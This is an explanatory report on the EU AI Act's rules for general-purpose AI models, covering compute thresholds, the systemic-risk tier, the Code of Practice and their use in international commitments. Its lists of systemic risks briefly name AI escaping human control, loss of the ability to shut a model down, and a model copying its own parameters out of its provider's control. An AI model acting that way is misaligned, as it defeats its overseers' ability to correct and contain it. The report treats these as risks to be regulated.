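# The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models as a basis for EU international commitments on AI

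## Background: the AI Act and what an international commitment needs

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. One part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Providers, the companies that develop these models and release them under their own name, have had legal duties under the Act since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has also been able to enforce those duties by fining providers and, in serious cases, taking a model off the European market.

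On its overview page, *AI Act*, the European Commission describes the law as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere and says it positions Europe to play a leading role globally. But people who work on AI governance disagree about whether an enforceable law at home gives the EU anything definite to promise other countries.

### How the EU made the Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes EU laws. The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, and the elected European Parliament then amend the proposal and must agree on a single text.

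In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha traces the Act back to 2018, when the Commission adopted an AI strategy and asked a group of experts to write ethics guidelines, but planned no new law. The experts then pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded binding duties, and some companies wanted legal certainty, so in February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper that sketched a regulation. Smuha gives two motives for the regulation, neither of which concerned agreements with other countries. The EU wanted to cover harms to health, safety and fundamental rights that older laws missed, and it feared that member states would each write their own AI rules and split the single market.

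The April 2021 draft contained no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. European Sources Online lists the dates of the law's passage. Article 113 of the Act sets when each part starts to apply, and the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, has since changed that article. Its current text is on ai-act-law.eu under *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

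- April 2021: the Commission publishes its draft.
- 6 December 2022: the Council adopts its position.
- 14 June 2023: the Parliament adopts its position.
- 9 December 2023: Council and Parliament reach an informal agreement.
- 13 June 2024: both institutions sign the Act, after formal votes in March and May.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- 2 February 2025: the bans on certain AI practices start to apply.
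- 2 August 2025: the duties on providers of general-purpose models start to apply.
- 27 July 2026: the Digital Omnibus enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's powers to enforce the model duties start to apply.
- 2 August 2027: providers of models already on the market before August 2025 must comply.
- 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, start to apply in two stages.

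For a year, then, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. According to the European Commission, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, spent that time receiving information from providers and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them about how they assess and reduce the most serious risks. These dialogues remain the AI Office's preferred tool after August 2026, and it reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

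The Act also applies to companies headquartered outside Europe. Its duties apply to providers that place a model "on the market", which means first making it available in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes downloads, cloud services, integration into an application and access through a programming interface. An American or Chinese company that offers its model to European customers therefore has the same duties as a French one.

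### Three kinds of commitment

Governments can commit themselves to one another on AI in three main ways.

A treaty is a legally binding agreement between states, or between states and an organisation such as the EU. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, governs every step in the life of an international agreement made by the EU (Genini, 2024). An agreement the EU has concluded binds its institutions and all its member states under Article 216 (*Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*).

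A political commitment is a public promise between governments without legal force. A government that breaks it faces political consequences, such as embarrassment or less trust the next time. Governments can also use this kind of document to make a joint appeal. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, the most capable models in existence, and for a possible international oversight body. Some texts of this kind have worked about as well as law, and governments have often copied them into later treaties or used them as models for national legislation.

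The remaining kind is recognition of another country's checks, usually through a mutual recognition agreement, which the EU uses for industrial goods. According to EUR-Lex's *Mutual recognition agreements*, the importing country accepts test results from approved bodies in the exporting country, so manufacturers do not have to test their products again on arrival. These bodies test against the importing country's rules. Each side keeps its own law and trusts the other side's approved bodies to apply it, which is a much smaller commitment than accepting the other side's rules as equivalent.

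*Recital 127*, in the AI Act's preamble, encourages the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements with countries outside the EU. Under *Article 39*, testing bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of European ones, but that article is in the chapter on high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Act has no approved testing bodies whose certificates another country could accept, because the AI Office supervises the providers itself. Anyone who wanted mutual recognition for models would have to design most of it from scratch.

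The value of a commitment depends on more than its legal form, since a treaty can contain only vague principles and a political statement can contain a precise promise with a deadline. A commitment is concrete when it includes a specific duty, someone has the power to impose that duty, and there is a way to show that those bound by it have met it.

If the EU promised Japan that it would "promote safe AI", nobody could say whether it had kept its word. Japanese officials would know what to look for if the EU instead promised that every provider of a top-tier model on the European market would report serious incidents to the Commission within a set time, that the Commission would fine those who did not, and that it would publish the number of reports each year. The AI Act already supplies a duty to report and an authority with the power to fine. I added the published count, and it is the weakest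 part in practice, because the technical compliance dialogues take place between the AI Office and the companies, and a foreign government learns from them only what the Commission can and does pass on.

### The case for domestic law first

Many people who want international rules for AI think a country should begin with its own law. For the EU, unlike an ordinary state, having its own law can also help establish its legal power to conclude an international agreement. The EU has only the powers its member states have given it, and one ground for concluding an agreement is that it would affect common EU rules. The AI Act now provides such rules.

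The EU does not run OpenAI or Google, so without a law, any promise it made about their behaviour would depend on their goodwill. Since August 2026 the Commission can demand documents from such companies, obtain access to their models, order them to reduce a risk, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international system that also starts with domestic law. Governments would first require their own companies to give notice of large training runs, protect their models against theft and share the results of safety tests. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would later harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Finally, countries without a certified regime would lose access to advanced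 AI chips.

Belfield wrote this in September 2024, when he could count the United States among the governments that regulated frontier AI. President Trump revoked the American executive order a few months later, so one of the main regimes that the agency would have harmonised is gone. Belfield's scheme also uses access to chips to bring countries in, whereas the EU can mainly offer access to its market. His order of steps still holds despite both differences, because national regimes must exist before an agency can monitor them.

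The Commission's legal powers may not be enough to make the EU's international commitments credible. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported on a letter in which researchers and civil society organisations urged the Commission to use its new enforcement powers, arguing that the regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. If they are right, foreign governments will judge the EU's promises by how the Commission has used those powers.

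A working law also gives the EU a text to offer in international negotiations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that chances for international cooperation on AI may be brief, and that a country with working rules others can adopt is the most likely to use them. The paper is about the United States and favours private oversight bodies over a statute like the EU's, so it supports making domestic rules first but not the EU's kind of rules. There is some sign of demand for the EU's rules, however. Smuha notes that countries elsewhere have begun to study the Act as a possible model, either to adapt it or to depart from it deliberately. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the Act a strong regulatory basis and pledged to keep seeking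 an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance.

### The case against

The obvious difficulty is that the most important AI companies are outside the EU. In EUalive's *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights*, Ruslan Stefanov, Tatyana Novossiolova and Dimitar Markov of the Center for the Study of Democracy, a research institute, cite figures showing that American developers made 50 of the notable models that appeared in 2025, Chinese developers 30 and European developers two. The EU can attach conditions to sales in Europe, but it has much less power over a model that a company trains in Texas and never offers to Europeans. Some of the dangers that worry governments, such as theft of a model or loss of control over it during testing, can also arise before any sale.

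Stefanov and his co-authors draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They argue that because Europe does not build the models, its main leverage over the companies that do is the single market and its rules. The disagreement depends on how much the European market is worth to providers. If it is worth more than the cost of compliance, they will follow the rules and may apply the same practices everywhere. A company that finds the rules too costly can keep its best model out of Europe, and an EU commitment would then cover only the models that remain.

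Another objection is that governments can reach agreements without a statute. One example is Donald Trump's AI pact of September 2026, which Euronews covered under the title *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). An arrangement like that can be ready in months, whereas the AI Act took more than five years to get from the Commission's draft to enforceable duties for model providers, and AI systems changed enormously in the meantime. But under a voluntary pact, nobody can compel a company that changes its mind to keep its commitments.

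Some researchers would start with international agreements, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists three substantive reasons for doing so. Checking compliance will probably require international cooperation, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. Harm from AI can also cross borders. Finally, competing states may neglect safety unless they agree not to. The first two reasons are reasonably compatible with passing a domestic law first and a treaty later. Competition is harder to reconcile with that order, because a government that regulates alone may fear handicapping its own industry and may relax its rules before any other country joins.

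The EU has already relaxed part of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Its preamble states that delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the level of protection stays the same. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in its WSGR Data Advisor that the amendment did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models. But the Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the same ordinary procedure they had used to pass it, and they could change the rules for general-purpose models the same way. A foreign government that relied on those rules would have no say in the change.

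A treaty would offer more protection here because it would bind the EU's institutions, including its lawmakers. That is a reason to sign one early, before domestic rules can be weakened, but also to have a law first, since a treaty can only lock in duties that people have already written down and agreed on.

### Four questions for each rule and each promise

The same four questions apply to the EU's rules for general-purpose models and to the promises it has made, or might make, to other countries.

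1. What does the rule require, or what has the EU promised? An answer should name the duty and the people who carry it.
2. Which provision stands behind it? This may be an article of the AI Act, an article of a treaty, or nothing more than a signature on a statement.
3. Can the EU deliver, and can it prove to an outsider that it has? The Commission may have the power to obtain a document from a company and still lack a way to show a partner government what it found.
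4. What has weakened it? Possible causes include postponed deadlines, simplified duties, too few staff, powers that the Commission leaves unused, and large countries that decline to take part.

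## The duties on general-purpose models and the systemic-risk tier

Chapter V of the AI Act contains the rules for general-purpose AI models. Article 53 places duties on every provider of such a model, and Article 54 concerns providers based outside the EU. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models belong to that tier. The Digital Omnibus changed dozens of provisions elsewhere in the Act, but the amendments on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page do not change these five articles.

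### Which models count as general-purpose

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies cannot easily check their models against that wording, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one addition or multiplication. The total used in training, called the training compute, grows with the size of the model and the amount of data.

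The Commission started from the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as general enough to count as general-purpose. It estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 floating-point operations. The Commission had dropped smaller models by academic groups and research non-profits from an earlier set of examples because it considered them unrepresentative.

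The rules exclude a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech, and they cover an unusually capable model below the 10^23 threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that when the guidelines appeared, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

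The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### What every provider must do

Article 53, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires a provider to write technical documentation of its model and keep it up to date. According to the Commission's FAQ, this covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The documentation is not public, but the AI Office can request it, and national authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain information for them.

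The provider must give a separate set of documents to companies that build products on the model, without waiting for a request. These documents describe the model's intended tasks, the provider's rules on acceptable use, the formats the model accepts and produces, what a company needs to integrate it, and where the training data came from. A business that puts a model into recruitment software, for example, has its own legal duties and could hardly meet them without knowing the model's limitations.

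The remaining duties concern training data. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for detecting and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office. This summary is the only document Article 53 requires it to make public.

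Until European technical standards exist, providers can show the Commission that they meet these duties by relying on the Code of Practice or by other adequate means. Article 78's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets among other things, cover any information the Commission obtains under Article 53. That is reasonable for providers, but a foreign government that wanted to check the EU's work could not get this information simply by asking for it.

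### What the systemic-risk tier adds

The text of Article 55, on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, gives providers of models with systemic risk four more duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise while the provider is still developing the model;
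- to record serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. The effect may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published when enforcement began, is more specific, naming incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights.

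The European Commission identifies serious incidents using the Act's list for AI systems: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Office adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out of the provider's control.

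These duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run that builds the model's general abilities. Anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. A provider therefore cannot assess the risks once at launch and then update the model for years without reassessing them.

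### How a model enters the tier

Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Epoch AI estimated that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

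Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects a provider to estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must report the compute to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the number. If the estimate is lower, the provider must still monitor the compute it actually uses, and the two weeks begin when it learns that the model will exceed the threshold.

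With the notification, a provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit actual or forecast benchmark results, along with details such as the model's size and training data. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk, and Article 55 requires them anyway. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If it agrees, the duties end on the day the provider hears of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

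The Commission can also put a model in the tier by designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, its independent expert advisers. This power matters for models below the 10^25 threshold. The recital on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* page lists criteria including the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and only with new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify the Commission, and the duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition.

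Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Unlike nearly all the other duties in Chapter V, this one falls on the EU itself, and another government could check compliance by looking at the published list.

### A worked estimate

For many language models, the European Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation of training compute:

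C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in floating-point operations, P the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The formula suits large "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

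Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is well above 10^23, so the company has the ordinary duties of Article 53. It is below 10^25, so the presumption of systemic risk does not apply. Now suppose the company uses the same data for a model with 400 billion parameters:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

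The larger model is over the line, and the company has to notify the Commission.

The smaller model may cross the threshold too. Providers often train a model further on model-generated text. Under the guidelines, the computation used to generate such data counts if the data is not public, and this includes samples the provider discards. If the 70-billion-parameter model generates 25 trillion tokens at two operations per parameter, that adds 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Training on the best tenth of them adds about 1.1 × 10^24. This brings a model that was well below the threshold to a total of roughly 1.1 × 10^25, which puts it in the systemic-risk tier.

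Providers can leave out the compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, and training a larger "parent" model whose abilities they pass on to a smaller one, a technique known as distillation. A distilled model can therefore be much more capable than one would expect from its own compute. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would have to notice the model and make a decision, whereas the presumption applies automatically.

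A provider can also calculate training operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. One of the Commission's reference models took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 operations if the chips run at half their peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks.

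Either method may be off by up to 30 percent, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model that used slightly more than 10^25. The Commission will rarely have a more accurate figure, because the company holds the training records.

### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, through a delegated act, which is a measure the Commission adopts under a power that lawmakers have given it. Under Article 97, the act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

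Pressure to update the threshold has grown. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, MLex, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. In February, an internal Commission note had placed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

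It is unclear whether the threshold of 10^25 operations should be raised or lowered. Better hardware makes a training run of that size cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. A small office has to supervise them all, which is an argument for raising the threshold. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, and a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 can do things that its 2023 predecessor could not. If the concern is what a model can do, rather than how it ranks against others, there is reason to keep the threshold where it is or even lower it.

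Whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier depends mostly on how it ranks against others, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission accordingly does not regard the term as a fixed level of capability. A model that helped with a cyberattack last year is no less useful to an attacker this year, but its provider has a better argument for leaving the tier once stronger models are on the market. This is a serious weakness for other countries, because their infrastructure does not become safer when a rival company releases a stronger model.

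### Companies that modify a model

The Act does not state when a business that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission considers it a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission applies this to modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the business cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model in the systemic-risk tier and a third of 10^23 for any other.

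A business above the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the modified one is too, and the business must notify the Commission like any other provider. The Commission expects few companies to reach the threshold for now, as the Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* notes.

The rule spares thousands of small firms a great deal of paperwork. It is less convincing as a safety rule, because removing an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes only a tiny fraction of that compute. The Commission reasons that an original provider cannot foresee the risks of very large modifications, which suggests that providers should consider smaller ones in their own risk assessments. In later answers, summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI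 models under AI Act*, the AI Office also considers how much operational control the modifying company has over the result. CADE adds that companies still find such distinctions hard to apply.

### Providers outside the EU

Article 2 applies these duties to foreign providers, even if they offer their model free of charge. Article 54 also requires them to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing the model there, which gives the Commission a contact in the EU even if the company's staff and servers are all elsewhere.

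The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly. It counts copying a model onto a customer's own computers, as well as a company's internal use of a model if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

If an American developer licenses its model to a Korean company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain, the Commission regards the model as being on the EU market and the American developer as its provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU from the distribution and use of its model, the Korean company becomes the provider. A contract clause can thus move the duties from the company that trained the model to one that may know little about the training. The EU could still truthfully tell other governments that a company is responsible for every general-purpose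 model in European products, but that company may be able to do little about the risks.

### Exclusions, open models and older models

The Act does not cover AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. National security remains the responsibility of the member states. A provider that sells a model to the public still keeps its duties if an army buys the same model. But a model built only for a defence ministry is outside the Act, so the EU could not use Chapter V to make commitments about it.

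The Act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market release. According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, by the professional association IAPP, Article 3 leaves these models out of the definition and Article 2 leaves them out of the Act's scope. This is hard to square with the duty to notify the Commission before training ends and with a model lifecycle that begins at pre-training. The most natural way to reconcile them is by the developer's intention, since the guidelines refer to companies that train a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. On this reading, a company that plans a release has early duties, while one that trains a powerful model purely for its own research has none. How far the exclusion covers models still in testing became a matter of dispute in 2026.

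Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public training-data summary, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data behind it. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, if the parameters and information about architecture and use are public, and if the provider does not make money from access. The European Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or require special permission above a certain number of users, but licences may contain proportionate safety restrictions. The Commission also counts collecting users' personal data as a form of payment. The exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk tier, whose providers have the full set of duties even if the models are open.

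The Omnibus did not change the later August 2027 deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Commission does not require providers to retrain these older models or make them unlearn data where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but providers must disclose and justify the gap. The extra time covers the model's entire lifecycle, and later development by the same provider counts as the same model. On this reading, a company could keep improving a model first released in July 2025, using the same pre-training run, and have no enforceable duties for it until August 2027. Until then, an EU promise about "all models on the European market" would be inaccurate.

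### Which duties the EU could promise to another country

The table takes each duty in its present wording and asks whether a foreign government could rely on it.

| Duty | Ready to promise? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training data (Article 53) | Yes | A template sets its form, and anyone can read the result |
| Published list of models with systemic risk (Article 52) | Yes | The Commission itself carries out the duty |
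| Notification within two weeks (Article 52) | Yes, as a rule | The deadline and the trigger are clear, but the notice is not public |
| Representative in the EU (Article 54) | Yes | Either a company has appointed one or it has not |
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Partly | An annex lists the minimum contents, but the file is confidential |
| Incident reports (Article 55) | Partly | The law names the recipient but gives no number of days |
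| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Hardly | The standard is EU copyright law, which other countries may not share |
| Evaluation and risk mitigation (Article 55) | No | The law sets no test and no acceptable level of risk |
| Cybersecurity (Article 55) | No | The law requires an "adequate" level and does not define it |

The duties that would protect people in other countries are too vague to promise internationally, and those that are ready to promise mostly concern paperwork. Lawmakers left the detail to the Code of Practice and future standards because a test written into the law in 2024 would have been out of date by the time anyone could enforce it. The Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first.

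A small addition to the incident-reporting duty would achieve more than one to any other duty. The AI Act already identifies who reports, to whom and about what, and the guidelines extend the duty to stolen parameters and models that copy themselves, which no country can contain alone. A usable commitment to a partner government would need a deadline in days and permission to share the essential facts despite the confidentiality rules. The Commission cannot offer that permission by citing Article 55 alone.

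Any EU promise about "models with systemic risk" also depends on a tier that the Commission can shrink by delegated act. A careful negotiator on the other side would ask for a fixed threshold in the agreement, such as 10^25 operations, or at least for notice before the EU changes its own.

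## The Code of Practice

The technical standards that lawmakers expected to fill in the details of Article 55 would not be ready by August 2025, so Article 56 told the AI Office to organise a code of practice in the meantime. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can choose whether to sign it.

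### How experts drafted it

Thirteen independent experts chaired the drafting (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*, 2025). Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, along with member states and European and international observers (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 (Freshfields, *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, 2025), and finished the code more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. Companies had a reason to stay involved, because without an adequate code by August 2025 the Commission could have written binding common rules itself.

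The safety chapter shrank during drafting, from 16 safety and security commitments in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final text. The drafters also dropped performance indicators, which would have made it easier to compare companies' work.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the chapter say they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that the threshold of 10^25 operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and ask the Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier. The chapter may be a poor fit for firms that reach the threshold later and lack a large safety department.

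### What following the Code does in law

Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard appears. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still fine a signatory for breaching Article 55. Following a harmonised standard would have more legal effect, because a provider that does so is legally presumed to comply.

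Companies that do not sign the Code have the same duties and must prove compliance in another way. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for proving compliance. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer. There is no deadline for signing.

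In practice, signing the code affects how the AI Office treats a company. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that the Commission's guidelines tell non-signatories to expect more requests for information and to supply more detail. Christoph thinks more companies will sign if the Office visibly does this. Fines may also differ, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

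### Transparency and copyright

Oliver and Bommasani's transparency chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three measures and a form. The provider fills in the form for each model, keeps it up to date, and makes the relevant parts available to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model.

The copyright chapter spells out the duty to have a copyright policy. Signatories agree to respect website owners' machine-readable opt-outs, such as those in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. They also agree to take technical steps against outputs that infringe copyright, forbid infringing uses in their terms, and give rights holders a contact and a way to complain (BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). At a meeting in July 2026, signatories and the AI Office discussed what companies must publish about their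 crawlers and how to notify rights holders automatically when that information changes.

### The ten safety and security commitments

The remaining chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A signatory makes ten commitments:

1. Write a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how the company manages systemic risks, follow it, and review it at least every 12 months.
2. Identify the systemic risks of each model and write scenarios of how they could cause harm.
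3. Analyse each risk by testing the model and gathering other evidence, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and keep monitoring after release.
4. Set criteria for an acceptable risk, and go ahead with a model only if it meets them.
5. Build safeguards that hold up against people who try to break them, such as filters on what the model accepts and produces.
6. Protect the model's parameters from theft until the company publishes or deletes them.
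7. Send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the release.
8. Give people at every level of the company clear responsibility for risk, with the staff, money and computing power they need.
9. Track serious incidents and report them within fixed times.
10. Keep detailed records for at least ten years after release, and publish summaries where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks. The first is that a model helps someone cause an attack or accident with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers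 believe or do. Each signatory also considers a longer list of examples, such as risks to privacy and democratic processes, and decides for itself which of them are systemic for its model.

### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Under the fourth commitment, the company decides whether to release a model using criteria it sets itself. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability that correspond to levels of risk, with at least one tier above any the model has reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide what risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case tests are wrong or safeguards fail.

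The chapter does not fix where a tier begins. One company might draw its line for biological weapons at a model that gives real help to someone with a biology degree, while a competitor might draw it at a model that teaches specialists something new. The AI Office could accept both justifications, and the second company could then release a model that the first would have to hold back.

The drafters had some reason for this, since there is no agreed scale for such capabilities. They also required companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods for testing and estimating risk, which should improve practice at the companies that lag behind. But the glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept among themselves, and state of the art as whatever goes beyond that. The companies therefore help to set the standard by which the AI Office judges them.

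Competition makes the problem worse. Some frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A government relying on a company's published threshold would want to know that the company might lower it in response to a competitor's release.

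### One model from framework to incident report

Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary company in California, is training a model that will exceed 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027 and wants to release the model in Europe on 1 June.

Larkfield must approve its Framework within four weeks of the notification, by 1 March, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The Framework has two tiers for cyberattack. A model in the lower tier helps a skilled attacker work faster, and one in the upper tier can break into a well-defended test network unaided. Larkfield also describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

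During training, the company runs quick automated tests at points it has chosen, for instance whenever the training compute doubles. Before release, it does the full assessment and must bring in outside evaluators. Larkfield picks the evaluators, but they must not depend on it financially or in any other way that would compromise them. They get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because they would learn little about what a model can do if it refused to answer. The chapter treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

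A company may go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, though it must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty. The second is when its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

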